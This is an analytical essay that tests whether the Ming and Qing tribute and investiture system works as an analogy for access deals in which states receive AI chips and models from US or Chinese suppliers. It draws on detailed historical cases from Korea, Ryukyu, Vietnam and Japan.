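# The Chinese tribute system as a model for AI access deals between states and developers

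## What is being compared, and how to judge a historical analogy

The tribute system is historians' name for the way Chinese emperors dealt with many foreign rulers, especially under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1912). Envoys from Korea, Vietnam, Siam, the Ryukyu Islands and other places brought goods and homage to the Chinese court. The emperor sent them home with gifts and permission to trade, and he formally confirmed many of their rulers in office. An access deal is an agreement that gives a state, or users in it, advanced AI chips, computing power or leading AI models on stated conditions. The main suppliers are the United States and China, or companies subject to their laws, and some politicians and businesspeople now describe the recipient countries as vassals.

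Suppose a much stronger power offers a government chips or models that the government cannot make itself, on the condition that it limit its dealings with the stronger power's rival. A cabinet member calls this tribute. Does the comparison help the government decide whether to sign, what to ask for, and how to prepare in case the supply stops?

Governments already have to choose whether to accept a supplier's conditions for access to AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cyber security, these may include limits on technical cooperation with China, security commitments and changes to what the state buys. The United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in its AI partnership with the United States. Access can also be cut off. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for non-US users after a US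 government directive that cited national security. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) notes that users had no prior notice. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time because, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. Trusted partners then received exemptions case by case.

### The two sides of the comparison

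Tribute, strictly speaking, was the goods and formal homage that a foreign ruler's envoys presented to the emperor on a fixed schedule. Investiture was the emperor's confirmation of that ruler's title, with a patent, a seal and the Chinese calendar. A vassal here means any state that sent tribute or took investiture, and such states usually governed themselves. Many benefited from the arrangement. Under the early Ming, the emperor's gifts and trade permits were worth more than the tribute, and the court had to ration the missions. Korean kings used investiture to strengthen their authority at home, while most Japanese rulers avoided it. Ming troops fought in Korea when Japan invaded in the 1590s, though a vassal could not normally count on such help. The relation could also begin by force, as when the Qing invaded Korea in 1636 and made it send tribute. Chinese courts had no term for the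 whole set of practices. John King Fairbank and Teng Ssu-yu developed the idea of a "tribute system" in the 1940s, and historians still dispute how much of a system it was.

On the AI side, compute means the advanced chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Some writers on safety, including Hatz (2025) in a footnote in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, tie the term to models that could have dangerous capabilities. Developers usually keep frontier models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, so they can cut a user off. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's consent, because its trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) are available. Nobody can switch it off from abroad, but whoever runs it still needs compute.

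Few firms can pay for all this, and nearly all of them are in two countries. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the combined power of the chips that train and run AI, and China had 15 percent. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion that year, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the field, rather than the state, because they have more money to spend on AI, and latecomers struggle because they have less. Segal expects the gap to widen if training continues to demand enormous amounts of energy and capital, and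 if models start to speed up the making of better models.

### Where the talk of AI vassals comes from

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing who once ran Google's business in China, said in March 2018 that some countries may have "no choice but to become a vassal state to the US or China". The remark came towards the end of *We Are Here To Create* (Lee 2018), a talk mostly about work and human purpose. He was thinking of populous countries with no AI companies. Their citizens use American or Chinese software, and their data enriches the firms that make it, while automation takes their jobs. Washington or Beijing can tax its AI companies to support displaced workers, but these countries have no such companies to tax. Nor can they grow as China did, by selling cheap factory labour, once robots do the factory work. Lee described their side of the bargain as "You got my data, I will do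 what you want". In exchange, the superpower would help to feed their poor. He called this very worrying, and the alternative he could see was disorder.

*The Economist* expanded the remark into a "neo-imperial order" in which other countries must become vassals of one AI superpower or the other if they want vital applications (quoted in Chavez 2023, *Vassals vs. Rivals*). Lee's vassal needs money, while *The Economist*'s needs the technology itself, which is much closer to what states bargained over in 2025 and 2026. Lee's book of the same year added the rival blocs. In Chandler's account (2018, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*), the two powers confront each other and force smaller countries to align.

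Five years later, Pablo Chavez, who had held senior policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, tested the prediction in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security. He argued mainly that the field had more competitors than Lee foresaw. Singapore, Britain and Canada ranked just behind the United States and China in one global ranking. India ranked fourteenth overall, but second for talent and fifty-ninth for infrastructure, so building infrastructure could raise its position considerably. Governments were also funding their own models and companies, including the Falcon model in the United Arab Emirates and the French start-up Mistral. Chavez granted that the United States and China might still pull away, since together they produced about half of the significant research and the next country produced five to seven percent. He also granted that many poorer countries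 risked vassalage because they would have to buy foreign AI for a while. He advised them to build up good national data and look for niches where open models would serve. He wanted the United States to help others compete and to lead an open system with agreed rules. He thought that if it held them back, they would put up barriers against American firms or move closer to China.

Later events have weakened the first half of that argument. Chavez counted the countries taking part, but a country can take part and still depend on its supplier, as his own examples show. Falcon, as he noted, was trained on Amazon's cloud. In the summer of 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was warning that Europe risked becoming a "vassal state", permanently dependent on American technology, according to Forsdick (2026), in *Europe's tech sovereignty is facing its biggest test yet*. Mensch sells the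 alternative, so his warning deserves some skepticism, but the June suspension had just given him an example. Chavez also doubted that the United States could do much to stop AI technology from spreading. He may still be right about know-how and open models, but he was plainly wrong about access to the best closed models.

Mensch uses "vassal" as a reproach, as does nearly everyone who uses the word now. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, used it that way at Davos in January 2026, in a speech about tariffs and Ukraine. The Washington Examiner's *European leaders insist 'shifting international order' is inevitable* (2026) reports that he contrasted the "happy vassal" with the "miserable slave". De Wever allows that a vassal might be happy, and the Chinese record supports this for some states and some periods, since the weaker side often got trade, gifts and standing while it ran its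 own affairs. Lee's vassal is worse off, because it does what it is told and lives on relief. Lee never mentioned Chinese tribute. A government that turned down a deal because someone had called it vassalage would be acting on Lee's picture or on a general dislike of the word, not on the history.

### A test for the analogy

People tend to choose historical analogies by surface resemblance. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein 2021), discussing the Vietnam comparison, quotes the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who wrote of decision makers who choose a precedent for its "superficial similarities" to the case in hand. *Analogy* (Gentner 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to find a persuasive analogy for a scenario that shared its underlying plot with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also looked like the film, 70 percent used the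 film as their analogy, compared with 30 percent when only the plot matched. Similarly, a minister at a signing ceremony in Washington may remind people of an envoy kneeling in Beijing only because both are paying a formal visit to somebody powerful.

This report treats an analogy as useful if the relations that produced an outcome in the first case are also present in the second. The test follows the philosopher Paul Bartha's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Bartha asks for a clear connection, within the known case, between the features the two cases share and the further feature being carried over. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case, or whether some critical difference rules it out. Counting similarities or differences is not enough, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion. The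 philosopher Mary Hesse held that any essential difference between two cases defeats the analogy, but *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* responds that nobody can tell which differences are essential until they know what the analogy is for.

English law offers an example. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. A lift is nothing like a bottle, but the relation between the careless firm and the person it hurt was the same. The principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, even though a crane is more like a lift than a bottle is, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about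 the defects.

Differences between the tribute system and AI access deals, such as the exchange of chips rather than silk or the absence of kneeling, weaken the comparison only when an inference depends on them. One such inference is that because vassals could leave the tribute relation without much loss, a state that signs an access deal can do the same. The nature of the goods matters a great deal to this argument, because hospitals and banks may come to rely on the models. Whether the emperor also sent silk matters little to the claim that weaker rulers valued his recognition for its effect on their rivals at home.

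Officials can use a cruder version of this exercise. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recounts how the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught them to list the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present one. May wanted at least three of each before going further. John F. Kennedy's advisers reasoned in a somewhat similar way during the Cuban missile crisis. They kept the comparison between an American air strike and Pearl Harbor, which counted against a surprise attack, and dropped the comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade. This is weak evidence for the method, because it is one case and it ended well. A list also leaves open which of its entries matter. Even so, a cabinet with only an afternoon to consider the analogy would do better with the list than with the word "tribute" alone.

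We can still learn from a comparison that fails the test. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics attack this parallel because AI is a general-purpose technology and a bomb is not, but she found that much of the works' value did not depend on a close likeness. Some of them use the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as a warning. On one reading, the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like a way to lock in American dominance, and an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would invite the same refusal. Hatz's sample includes only writers who already thought the nuclear case worth studying, so it shows how people use the analogy but is weaker evidence that their lessons are right. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses a different analogy, the struggle of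 states to control their own oil, which is a natural source of lessons about who owns a resource. The tribute analogy is worth using if it explains something that the oil and nuclear analogies do not, most likely the exchange of status for goods.

### Four questions

Four questions put the test to work on access deals.

1. What does recognition do? Recognition is one party's public acknowledgement of the other's status, as superior, as lawful ruler or as trusted partner. The emperor's confirmation could strengthen a king against his rivals, and the king's homage supported the emperor's claim to stand above other rulers. States still care how they rank: Canada's spending on its own compute, in the reading of *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, signals that the country is a peer in the global market. If a "trusted partner" label brings a government nothing except a licence to buy, the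 old motives for seeking recognition do not carry over.

2. Which way does value flow? The early Ming court gave out more than it took in. Lee's vassal hands over its data and its obedience. A state with an access deal may pay the full market price, or invest in the supplier's own country on top. The answer bears on who would lose more if the relation ended, and so on who can threaten to end it.

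3. How far does the weaker side really comply? Korea sent tribute to the Qing and went on using the calendar of the fallen Ming at home. This is partial acceptance: performing the outward forms of a hierarchy while rejecting, reinterpreting or evading part of what they claim. A state could likewise promise to keep Chinese equipment out of its networks and leave some of it running. How long that lasts depends on what the stronger side can see and on how much it cares.

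4. Who are the parties? Tribute joined one ruler to another. An access deal often has a company in the middle, and the company has interests of its own. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a quarrel over tax or content moderation, with no order from any government. In June 2026 the order did come from a government, and Anthropic, which had to carry it out, was the party its foreign customers had contracts with.

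## How tribute and investiture worked, step by step

Because the relation was between rulers, the two sides had to renew it whenever a vassal king died. The renewal of 1803 to 1808 in Ryukyu, the island kingdom that is now Okinawa, is easy to follow because its papers survive in English. Seward, the American minister in Beijing, sent them to Washington in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Evarts* in 1879, when China and Japan were quarrelling over the islands.

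Ryukyu was a more willing vassal than most. *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception* (Cha 2011) names only Ryukyu and Korea, under its Joseon dynasty (1392 to 1897), as states that could regularly receive the Ming emperor's envoys and hold the investiture ceremony at home. In most other places the Ming could not count on their envoys' safety, and a Javanese kingdom kidnapped and killed one envoy.

### A king dies in Ryukyu

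When a Ryukyuan king died, his officials first reported the death to Fuzhou, the Chinese port that handled Ryukyu's affairs. A second mission, usually a few years later, asked the emperor to invest the heir. It brought a declaration, sealed by many officials from ministers down to local lords, that the heir was the rightful king and had their loyalty. SamuraiWiki's *Chinese investiture envoys*, an online encyclopedia entry that relies heavily on the historian Ch'en Ta-tuan, describes this procedure. After the Japanese domain of Satsuma invaded the islands in 1609, the heir also needed Satsuma's approval, which the Ryukyuans took care to hide from the Chinese.

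The heir Shō Kō (Shang Han in Seward's papers) petitioned for investiture in 1807. The last king to receive it had died in 1803, and the next had died before he could ask for it. Shō Kō named the kings whom Qing emperors had invested since 1655, described his islands as a frontier post that he guarded for the emperor, and asked for the same favour. He wrote of the royal title, "I dare not style myself so without authority." He had already been on the throne for several years, so the emperor was confirming a succession that the Ryukyuans had settled themselves.

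The emperor appointed two envoys: a reviser at the Hanlin Academy (the court's college of scholars) and an under-secretary at the Board of Works. The court picked such men for their classical education, since they had nothing to negotiate, and dressed them far above their rank. An investiture party usually had 300 to 800 people, including sailors and merchants, and stayed for four to eight months.

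The envoys performed two rites in the autumn of 1808. (Seward gives 1809, but the emperor dated the patent to the thirteenth year of his reign, which was 1808.) At the rite on 1 October, Shō Kō, the new king, accepted an order that posthumously made his predecessor king and another that commanded worship for the two late kings. He kowtowed before a memorial tablet, kneeling three times and bowing nine times. The envoys lit incense and offered liquor, and a Chinese official read out a memorial and burned it.

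The investiture followed on 15 November. By custom, the envoys carried the patent, the emperor's proclamation and his gifts in procession to Shuri castle, past large crowds. The king and his officials, lined up by rank, kowtowed to these objects as they would have to the emperor. In the courtyard, the king knelt while an official read the edict aloud and gave him his title, then kowtowed again for the gifts and the documents. Chinese custom required him to return the documents, but Ryukyuan kings always asked to keep them. The envoys always asked to see the ones from earlier reigns first, and this exchange became part of the ceremony. Shō Kō reported to the emperor that he had put his in the treasury. After the investiture, the kingdom sent one more embassy to give thanks. When people in Okinawa first re-enacted the ceremony in 2004, it took nearly nine hours.

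The emperor addressed part of the proclamation to Shō Kō's subjects, telling officials, scholars and common people to support and revere their king. He told the king to keep order on the frontier. A large crowd had seen the document arrive, so a rival for the throne would have had to explain it away.

The envoys did not bring a new seal for each king. The Qing had issued Ryukyu's in 1654, after refusing to invest anyone until the kingdom returned its seal from the Ming, whom they had just overthrown. The calendar was a separate favour. Using it meant dating documents by the emperor's reign. Under the Ming, only Korea received copies at the yearly ceremony, one for the king and a hundred for his people. The calendars were valued enough that, as Cha records, students at the imperial academy in Beijing once demonstrated because officials had shared them out unfairly.

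A dispute from the 1590s shows how much the Ryukyuan kings valued the ceremony itself. Japan was at war in Korea and the sea was dangerous, so the Ming suggested investing the king through his envoys in Fuzhou or sending a small military party. Either option would have been much cheaper for Ryukyu and kept the trade open. The Ryukyuans insisted on a full mission led by a civil official, and got it in 1606. The court could be just as insistent. In 1663 Qing envoys arrived to invest a king who had not asked for it and whose castle had burned down three years before.

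### Who could come, and how often

The early Ming banned all foreign trade that did not accompany tribute, including private voyages by their own subjects. Merchants on tribute ships paid no duty. A ruler who wanted to obtain Chinese goods legally had to send an embassy with acceptable presents and a letter in classical Chinese, so the schedule of embassies became a quota on trade. The Ming eased the ban in 1567 and the Qing lifted theirs in 1684, so the quota mattered most in the first two centuries of Ming rule.

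The rules varied considerably between vassals. Cha gives the rules for Ryukyu and Southeast Asia, Otis counts the Korean embassies, and SamuraiWiki lists the limits on Japan.

| Vassal | Permitted interval | Other limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, under the Ming | Three regular embassies a year | 40 days in Beijing | Extra embassies for funerals and other occasions |
| Ryukyu | Yearly until 1474, then every two years | 150 people, raised to 200 in 1689 | Extra ships to Fujian |
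| Vietnam, Champa and Siam, under the Ming | Every three years | Three to five envoys | Embassies almost every year |
| Japan, after 1453 | Every ten years | Three ships, about 300 people | Embassies every seven to sixteen years |

After a report in 1475 that Ryukyuan delegates had robbed and murdered people in Fujian while trading there privately, the Ming cut Ryukyu's missions from one a year to one every two years. The Ming explained that the emperor wished to spare a distant vassal the effort. Ryukyu begged for the old schedule without success. Surviving records list 347 Ryukyuan missions to China over about five centuries. That is more than the roughly 300 it would have sent at one a year to 1474 and one every two years until the last in 1875, though some of the extra missions must have been embassies of thanks or congratulation.

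Japan's merchants also needed a tally, a numbered certificate that Chinese officials checked against the matching half in their own records. The Ming issued tallies to fifteen countries, beginning with Siam in 1383, and began sending them to Japan after the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu accepted the title "King of Japan" at the start of the fifteenth century. They issued a new set for each reign. The *Chart of the Japanese Embassies to the Ming Court* shows the embassy of 1468 returning unused tallies from an earlier reign and taking new ones home. Officials also inspected the cargo at Ningbo, the port of entry. Olah (2017) finds descriptions of these inspections in three of the Japanese envoys' journals.

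In 1453 nine Japanese ships arrived with 1,200 people, of whom more than 350 went on to the capital. The Ming then imposed the limits in the table. According to SamuraiWiki, the limit was 300 men per ship, but the embassy of 1477 brought 300 on three ships, so a limit of 300 for the whole embassy looks more likely. SamuraiWiki counts 84 ships on seventeen missions between 1404 and 1547, so all of Japan's lawful trade with China averaged a little over one ship every two years.

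Because there were so few places, the tally became worth fighting over. In 1523 two great Japanese families, the Ōuchi and the Hosokawa, each sent a mission to Ningbo and quarrelled over whose tally was valid. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the Ōuchi party decided that its rivals had bribed the port officials. It killed many of the Hosokawa party, burned their ship, seized the senior Chinese official in the town and put to sea. Cha writes that the Ming broke off relations, though two more missions followed, in 1539 and the late 1540s. Demand for trade remained after the Ming closed the legal route, and smuggling and piracy grew into a crisis along the coast.

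### What changed hands

*The Tribute Trade System and Modern Asia* (Hamashita, 1988) describes three kinds of exchange around a tribute mission. The envoys presented tribute and the emperor gave gifts in return. A limited number of merchants attached to the embassy then sold a limited quantity of goods under licence at the envoys' hostel in Beijing. Other merchants traded at the frontier or at the port the court had assigned to the envoys' country.

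Hamashita, an economic historian, argues that even the first of these was a sale. The court paid for tribute goods at fixed rates that loosely followed Beijing market prices, and foreign envoys complained when the rates fell below the market. The court often paid in paper money. A chief in southwestern China received a hundred taels in notes for each horse (a tael was about 37 grams of silver), but by 1425 Ming notes were worth 2 percent of their face value. Hamashita thinks people kept coming because prices inside China differed from prices outside it. Tribute missions were the official part of a much larger Asian trade, run by Chinese merchants and paid for in silver. Ryukyu sent missions to Japan as well as China, and Vietnam took tribute from Laos. When the Portuguese and the Dutch arrived, they had to trade within the same network. Cha thinks Hamashita stretches the idea too far, since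 it includes regions that had no tribute relation with China.

The two historians also seem to disagree about who profited. Cha puts the emperor's gifts at several times the value of the tribute. The rates Hamashita describes could be low by Beijing standards and still far above what the goods had cost at home, so both may be right. The vassals' behaviour favours Cha, at least for the sea traders. Siam and Champa sent embassies nearly every year, although they were allowed only one every three years, and they probably would not have done so at a loss.

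Korea was different, because on balance its court lost money on the relationship. The first tribute it sent to the Qing, in 1636, comprised 28 kinds of goods, including a hundred taels of gold, a thousand of silver, and rice, furs, paper and ginseng. Hamashita lists the prescribed gifts in the Ming period as a hundred taels of silver, sixteen bolts of cloth, books and musical instruments. The Ming also asked for horses, and at times for girls and eunuchs, according to SamuraiWiki. Korea gave Chinese embassies to Seoul about four times as much as its own envoys received in Beijing, by SamuraiWiki's estimate. Even late in the Qing, one such visit cost Korea roughly 20,000 taels of silver. Korean envoys recovered some of the expense by selling surplus goods to Chinese merchants.

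Ryukyu profited from its own tribute voyages to China but bore the cost when Chinese missions came to invest its king. Hosting a mission cost about 320,000 taels, much of which the kingdom often had to borrow from Satsuma. In 1808 the emperor's presents to King Shō Kō and his queen came to fifty pieces of silk. The visitors also brought goods to sell. In 1719 these were worth 2,000 kan of silver, but Ryukyu had set aside only 500 kan, nearly two tonnes, to buy them. The Ryukyuan minister Sai On bargained the price down to 600 kan for everything, but by then the visitors had stayed an extra three and a half months at Ryukyu's expense. After a worse quarrel in 1756, the Qing executed some of the visitors and returned the 50,000 ounces of silver that the king had offered as compensation for the mission's shipwreck on the way. The emperor wanted Ryukyu's homage, and that homage looked bad when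 traders used his name to squeeze money from its king. In 1836 the court banned the envoys' staff from bringing any trade goods.

### Why the court paid, and why it rationed

Ming officials understood that they were trading gifts for political benefits. Qiu Jun, a senior scholar-official, warned in 1487 that without limits on tribute the government would chase "empty glory" and suffer real harm, because many envoys came for goods to resell. Processions of foreign envoys were still useful at home because they showed Chinese subjects that the emperor's virtue reached abroad, so the envoys' manners mattered. Cha quotes Ming complaints about envoys who left their seats, gorged themselves or sat shaking their legs at banquets. Only the Koreans and Ryukyuans dressed and behaved well enough to keep their invitations. The gifts also helped keep the borders quiet. The northern nomads were stronger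 in battle, and the Ming paid them heavily under the name of tribute.

Each extra embassy cost the court more money but added little to its prestige. The court gave the visitors presents and also lodged them at public expense (Sesko 2013, *Japanese Sword Trade with Ming China*). Korea sent five missions in 1372 alone, and the first Ming emperor complained that this was excessive. Smuggling was another reason to limit embassies, as the Ryukyuans had shown, and so was security, even with Korea, the best-behaved vassal. The Ming confined Korean envoys to set routes and lodgings and banned the export of history books. When one envoy, Heo Bong, arranged to see a Chinese friend in Beijing, an official from the hostel followed him to find out whom he was meeting.

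The vassals wanted different things, and this affected how long they stayed. Chen (2019), in *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia*, concludes that Korea and Vietnam sought legitimacy and safety, since they could trade with China across the land border anyway. Ryukyu wanted security and commerce, and for almost two centuries it held a privileged place carrying goods between China and the rest of maritime Asia. Japan's shoguns wanted only to profit from trade. Once private merchants could supply Chinese goods, Japan had little reason to stay, and it was the first of the four to leave.

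### The daily business of the border

Chen, a historian at Shandong University, also shows how much ordinary administration the relationship involved. Officials on the two sides corresponded by *ziwen*, a form of letter that Chinese offices of equal rank sent each other. Korea sent its letters in the king's name, mostly to the Board of Rites in Beijing, with a lesser envoy and without the ceremony of a tribute mission.

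Much of the correspondence concerned crime. Koreans crossed into Manchuria to hunt and dig ginseng, and judges from both courts jointly tried the offenders. For a murder on Chinese soil, the two sides sent judicial officers to one of two towns in Manchuria, or the Koreans held the trial themselves. When Korea complained in 1701 about Chinese fishing boats off its coast, the Board of Rites told it to record the crews' names and home towns so that officials in those towns could punish them. A few months later Korea reported more boats, and the Board ordered an investigation. Each side fed, clothed and sent home the other's shipwrecked sailors. In 1831 villagers in Zhejiang looted a Korean wreck, and the county magistrate arrested five of them. The emperor ordered the county to pay for what was still missing.

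The same channel carried news of pirates from Ryukyu and was used with Vietnam for border trade and land disputes, including one over more than a hundred *li* (some fifty kilometres) of tribal land containing silver and copper. Most of Chen's cases come from Korea under the Qing, the closest of these relations, and from official compilations, which are likely to make cooperation look smooth. They still show that officials could deal with each other fairly equally within a ceremonial hierarchy, and that a weaker state could use the channel to make the stronger one discipline its own people.

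### Protection: Korea, 1592 to 1598

Chen holds that the Ming and Qing courts always accepted a duty to defend their vassals. The strongest evidence is the Ming defense of Korea, which began in 1592 after Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just united Japan, invaded. His troops moved quickly on the capital, and the Koreans appealed to the Ming Ministry of War. The Ming first sent a small force, which failed. The general Li Rusong then brought the main army and retook Pyongyang and Kaesong, but lost momentum after a defeat at Byeokjegwan, near Seoul. In the peace talks that followed, Japan demanded four Korean provinces and the Ming refused. When the Japanese attacked again in 1597, the Ming sent an army of 70,000.

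The Japanese had left Korea by December 1598. Hideyoshi had died that September and his successors had decided to withdraw, so the Ming and Korean forces were only partly responsible for the departure. The official Ming history puts the cost of the war at more than seven million taels of silver. The Ming troops went home soon afterward and left Korea to its king.

Korea, a vassal in mortal danger, got real help and kept its territory, though the help came with heavy burdens. It is less clear that Korea got this help because it was a vassal. Hideyoshi planned to invade China through Korea, and his side had even drawn up candidates for a Japanese-appointed "prime minister of China". The Ming would have had good reason to fight him in Korea even if Korea had never sent tribute.

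Ryukyu is a useful comparison because it was nearly as loyal as Korea but lay out at sea. When Satsuma conquered it in 1609, the Ming sent no army. Seward, summarizing the later Qing position, wrote that the Chinese did not consider themselves bound to assist the islanders. In the nineteenth century, the Qing did send troops into Vietnam, which shares a border with China, to help its rulers against rebels. Protection seems to have depended on geography and on what the danger meant for China itself. Tribute gave states a way to appeal for help and gave China a respectable reason to provide it.

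Investiture also did not protect a vassal from the emperor. After a usurper in Vietnam had killed members of a family that the Ming recognised, the Yongle emperor invaded in 1406 and annexed the country. The Ming gave it up only after long resistance. Huh (2024), reviewing a book by the historian Sixiang Wang, draws the same lesson from this case.

### From the Opium War to Shimonoseki

Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and the treaties that followed up to 1854 opened Chinese ports to Western trade on Western terms. Tribute continued alongside this "treaty system" for decades, although older accounts say the treaties replaced it. The Qing invested their last Ryukyuan king in 1866, a generation after the first treaty. Tribute ended because other powers took China's vassals or the vassals stopped sending missions.

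Siam stopped sending tribute. In 1884 the Chinese reformer Cheng Guanying told a Siamese consul in Singapore that this was a crime, and that international law did not justify it either. The consul replied that if China wanted a treaty, it could receive him in Guangdong or Tianjin and negotiate.

The Chinese minister in Tokyo protested in 1878 that the Ryukyu islands were a dependency of China, and the court asked Ulysses Grant, the former American president, to mediate, but Japan annexed them in 1879. According to Seward, the Chinese wanted the missions and investitures restored, and would not have objected if the islanders went on paying Satsuma's yearly rice, about 500 tons, to Japan. The court was defending the recognition that the missions and investitures gave it. Seward thought the islands were worth little to China and the grievance was one of pride.

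When France moved to take Vietnam, the Qing insisted that Vietnam was its vassal, backed an irregular force there called the Black Flag Army, and then fought France directly, before accepting French control in 1885. The Qing took a new approach in Korea after Japan used a gunboat to open Korean ports in the 1870s. Qing officials persuaded the Koreans to sign treaties with the United States, Britain, Germany and others, hoping the powers would hold one another back. They also installed a resident in Seoul, Yuan Shikai, which Chen calls an unusual departure from the habit of leaving vassals to govern themselves. China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894, and in the 1895 Treaty of Shimonoseki the defeated Qing recognised Korea as fully independent and agreed that Korean tribute and ceremonies would cease.

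Chen blames the system's collapse on Qing weakness and foreign aggression, but also on its structure. Each vassal had a relationship with the emperor, but these relationships did not form an alliance. When China itself was in danger, the vassals did not join together to defend it, and the court had never asked them to. Seward noted that the court did not require Ryukyu's help in war. This is a little too sweeping, because Korea sent more than ten thousand men to fight beside the Ming against the Manchus in 1619, and lost. But no league of vassals ever formed. A league probably could not have stopped France or Japan, given how weak the vassals were by then. Without one, the two powers could deal with Ryukyu, Vietnam and Korea separately, and did so in only sixteen years.

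## How far the vassals accepted it, and which account of it to use

The emperor could check whether a vassal's envoys came on time, bowed correctly and dated their letters by his reign, but he could not easily check what the vassal's officials wrote and worshipped at home. Most of the evidence that vassals only partly accepted the system comes from these practices at home, and it differs a good deal from one vassal to the next.

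### Korea

Korea is the standard example of a willing vassal, and under the Ming it mostly was one, but it first had to choose between the Ming and the Mongols. The Ming drove the Mongols out of Beijing in 1368, but the Mongols kept power in Manchuria for another twenty years. The last kings of Goryeo, Korea's ruling dynasty, took titles from the Ming while working closely with the Mongols. When the Ming moved to take over land in the north of the peninsula that the Mongols had governed, King U ordered his army into Ming territory. His general Yi Seong-gye turned the army round in 1388, deposed the king, and in 1392 founded the Joseon dynasty, which made alliance with the Ming its policy. The historian Song Nianshen writes in *'Tributary' from a Multilateral and Multilayered Perspective* that the Ming let the new king extend his rule in the northwest, and generally gave way in later disputes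 over land and border tribes.

After the Ming armies came to Korea's aid in the 1590s, Korea's alliance with the Ming became closer to devotion. In 1636 the Manchu ruler Hong Taiji proclaimed himself emperor of the Qing, and the Korean court refused to acknowledge him, although the Manchus had already beaten Korea in 1627. Hong Taiji invaded that winter. Early in 1637 King Injo came out of his besieged fortress, knelt three times and bowed nine times. He had to give up his Ming patent and seal, adopt the Qing calendar, send his sons as hostages and supply troops against the Ming.

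From then on Korea sent tribute to the Qing but honoured the Ming at home. Scholars went on using the Ming calendar informally for more than two hundred years. In 1704 the court built an altar in the palace grounds to the Ming emperor who had sent the armies against Hideyoshi. Envoys who had once titled their diaries as journeys to an audience with Heaven now wrote of journeys to Yan, an old name for the Beijing region. The political scientist Ji-Young Lee finds in *China's Hegemony* (2017) that the missions had become "humiliating drudgery" for the envoys.

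Song Nianshen thinks Korea took almost a century to accept the Qing wholeheartedly, and did so because the Qing kept the region secure, cut the tribute and left Korea to govern itself. Before then, Korea's mistrust led it to obstruct the Qing. The Qing wanted to survey the border because they were worried about Russia, but the Koreans thought the Manchus were preparing to retreat to their homeland, and found excuses to delay the work from 1691 to 1711. In 1712 they received the commissioner but, by Song's account, misled him about where the two boundary rivers rose. The stone he put up gave Korea land it had never held. Song relies here on a Chinese history of a border that Chinese and Korean historians still argue about, but the obstruction alone shows that Korea was far from obedient.

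### Vietnam

China ruled northern Vietnam for most of the thousand years before the tenth century. Later Vietnamese rulers presented themselves to the Chinese court as kings, but at home they were emperors with their own reign names and their own sacrifices to Heaven. Many signed their letters to China with a name they used for nothing else.

Vietnamese rulers sought investiture from China even after defeating its armies. Lê Lợi drove out the Ming occupation in 1427, and the next year his adviser Nguyễn Trãi wrote a proclamation that placed Vietnam's dynasties alongside China's, each with emperors in its own land. Lê Lợi still asked the Ming for investiture. They gave him a provisional title in 1431 and made his son king in 1436. Quang Trung, who had come to power by rebellion, routed a Qing army at Hanoi in 1789 and asked for investiture within months. The Qianlong emperor invited him to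 the celebrations for the emperor's eightieth birthday, but by most accounts he sent a double.

Mạc Đăng Dung bargained from a much weaker position. He had taken the throne in 1527, and the family he displaced appealed to the Ming, who gathered an army on the border. In 1540 he went to the frontier pass barefoot, with a cord around his neck, and submitted. The Ming reduced the country on paper from a kingdom to a commissioner's office and made him commissioner. His family went on ruling in Hanoi as emperors for another half century.

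The historian Truong Buu Lam concluded that Vietnam's kings paid tribute to keep China from interfering in their affairs. This is consistent with research, reviewed by Ku (2020) in *China–Southeast Asia Relations*, which found that the missions cost Vietnam more than China's gifts were worth. But at least some of the deference was sincere. Liam Kelley, another historian, read the poems that Vietnamese envoys wrote on the road to Beijing and found that they were proud to belong to a civilisation centred there, even while they served a ruler who called himself emperor.

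### Japan

Japanese rulers had objected to China's claim to superiority long before the Ming. A letter to the Sui emperor Yang, in the early seventh century, greeted him as one Son of Heaven writing to another. In 1382 Prince Kanenaga told the Ming that the world "does not belong to a single ruler". Ashikaga Yoshimitsu was therefore unusual in accepting the title "King of Japan", and he wanted the trade that came with it. His son Yoshimochi sent the Ming envoys away. Later shoguns resumed the missions and used the title again in letters to China, but generations of Japanese writers denounced Yoshimitsu for signing himself the emperor's subject. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, avoided the word "king" even when they wrote to Korea, and from 1636 called themselves "Great Prince" instead.

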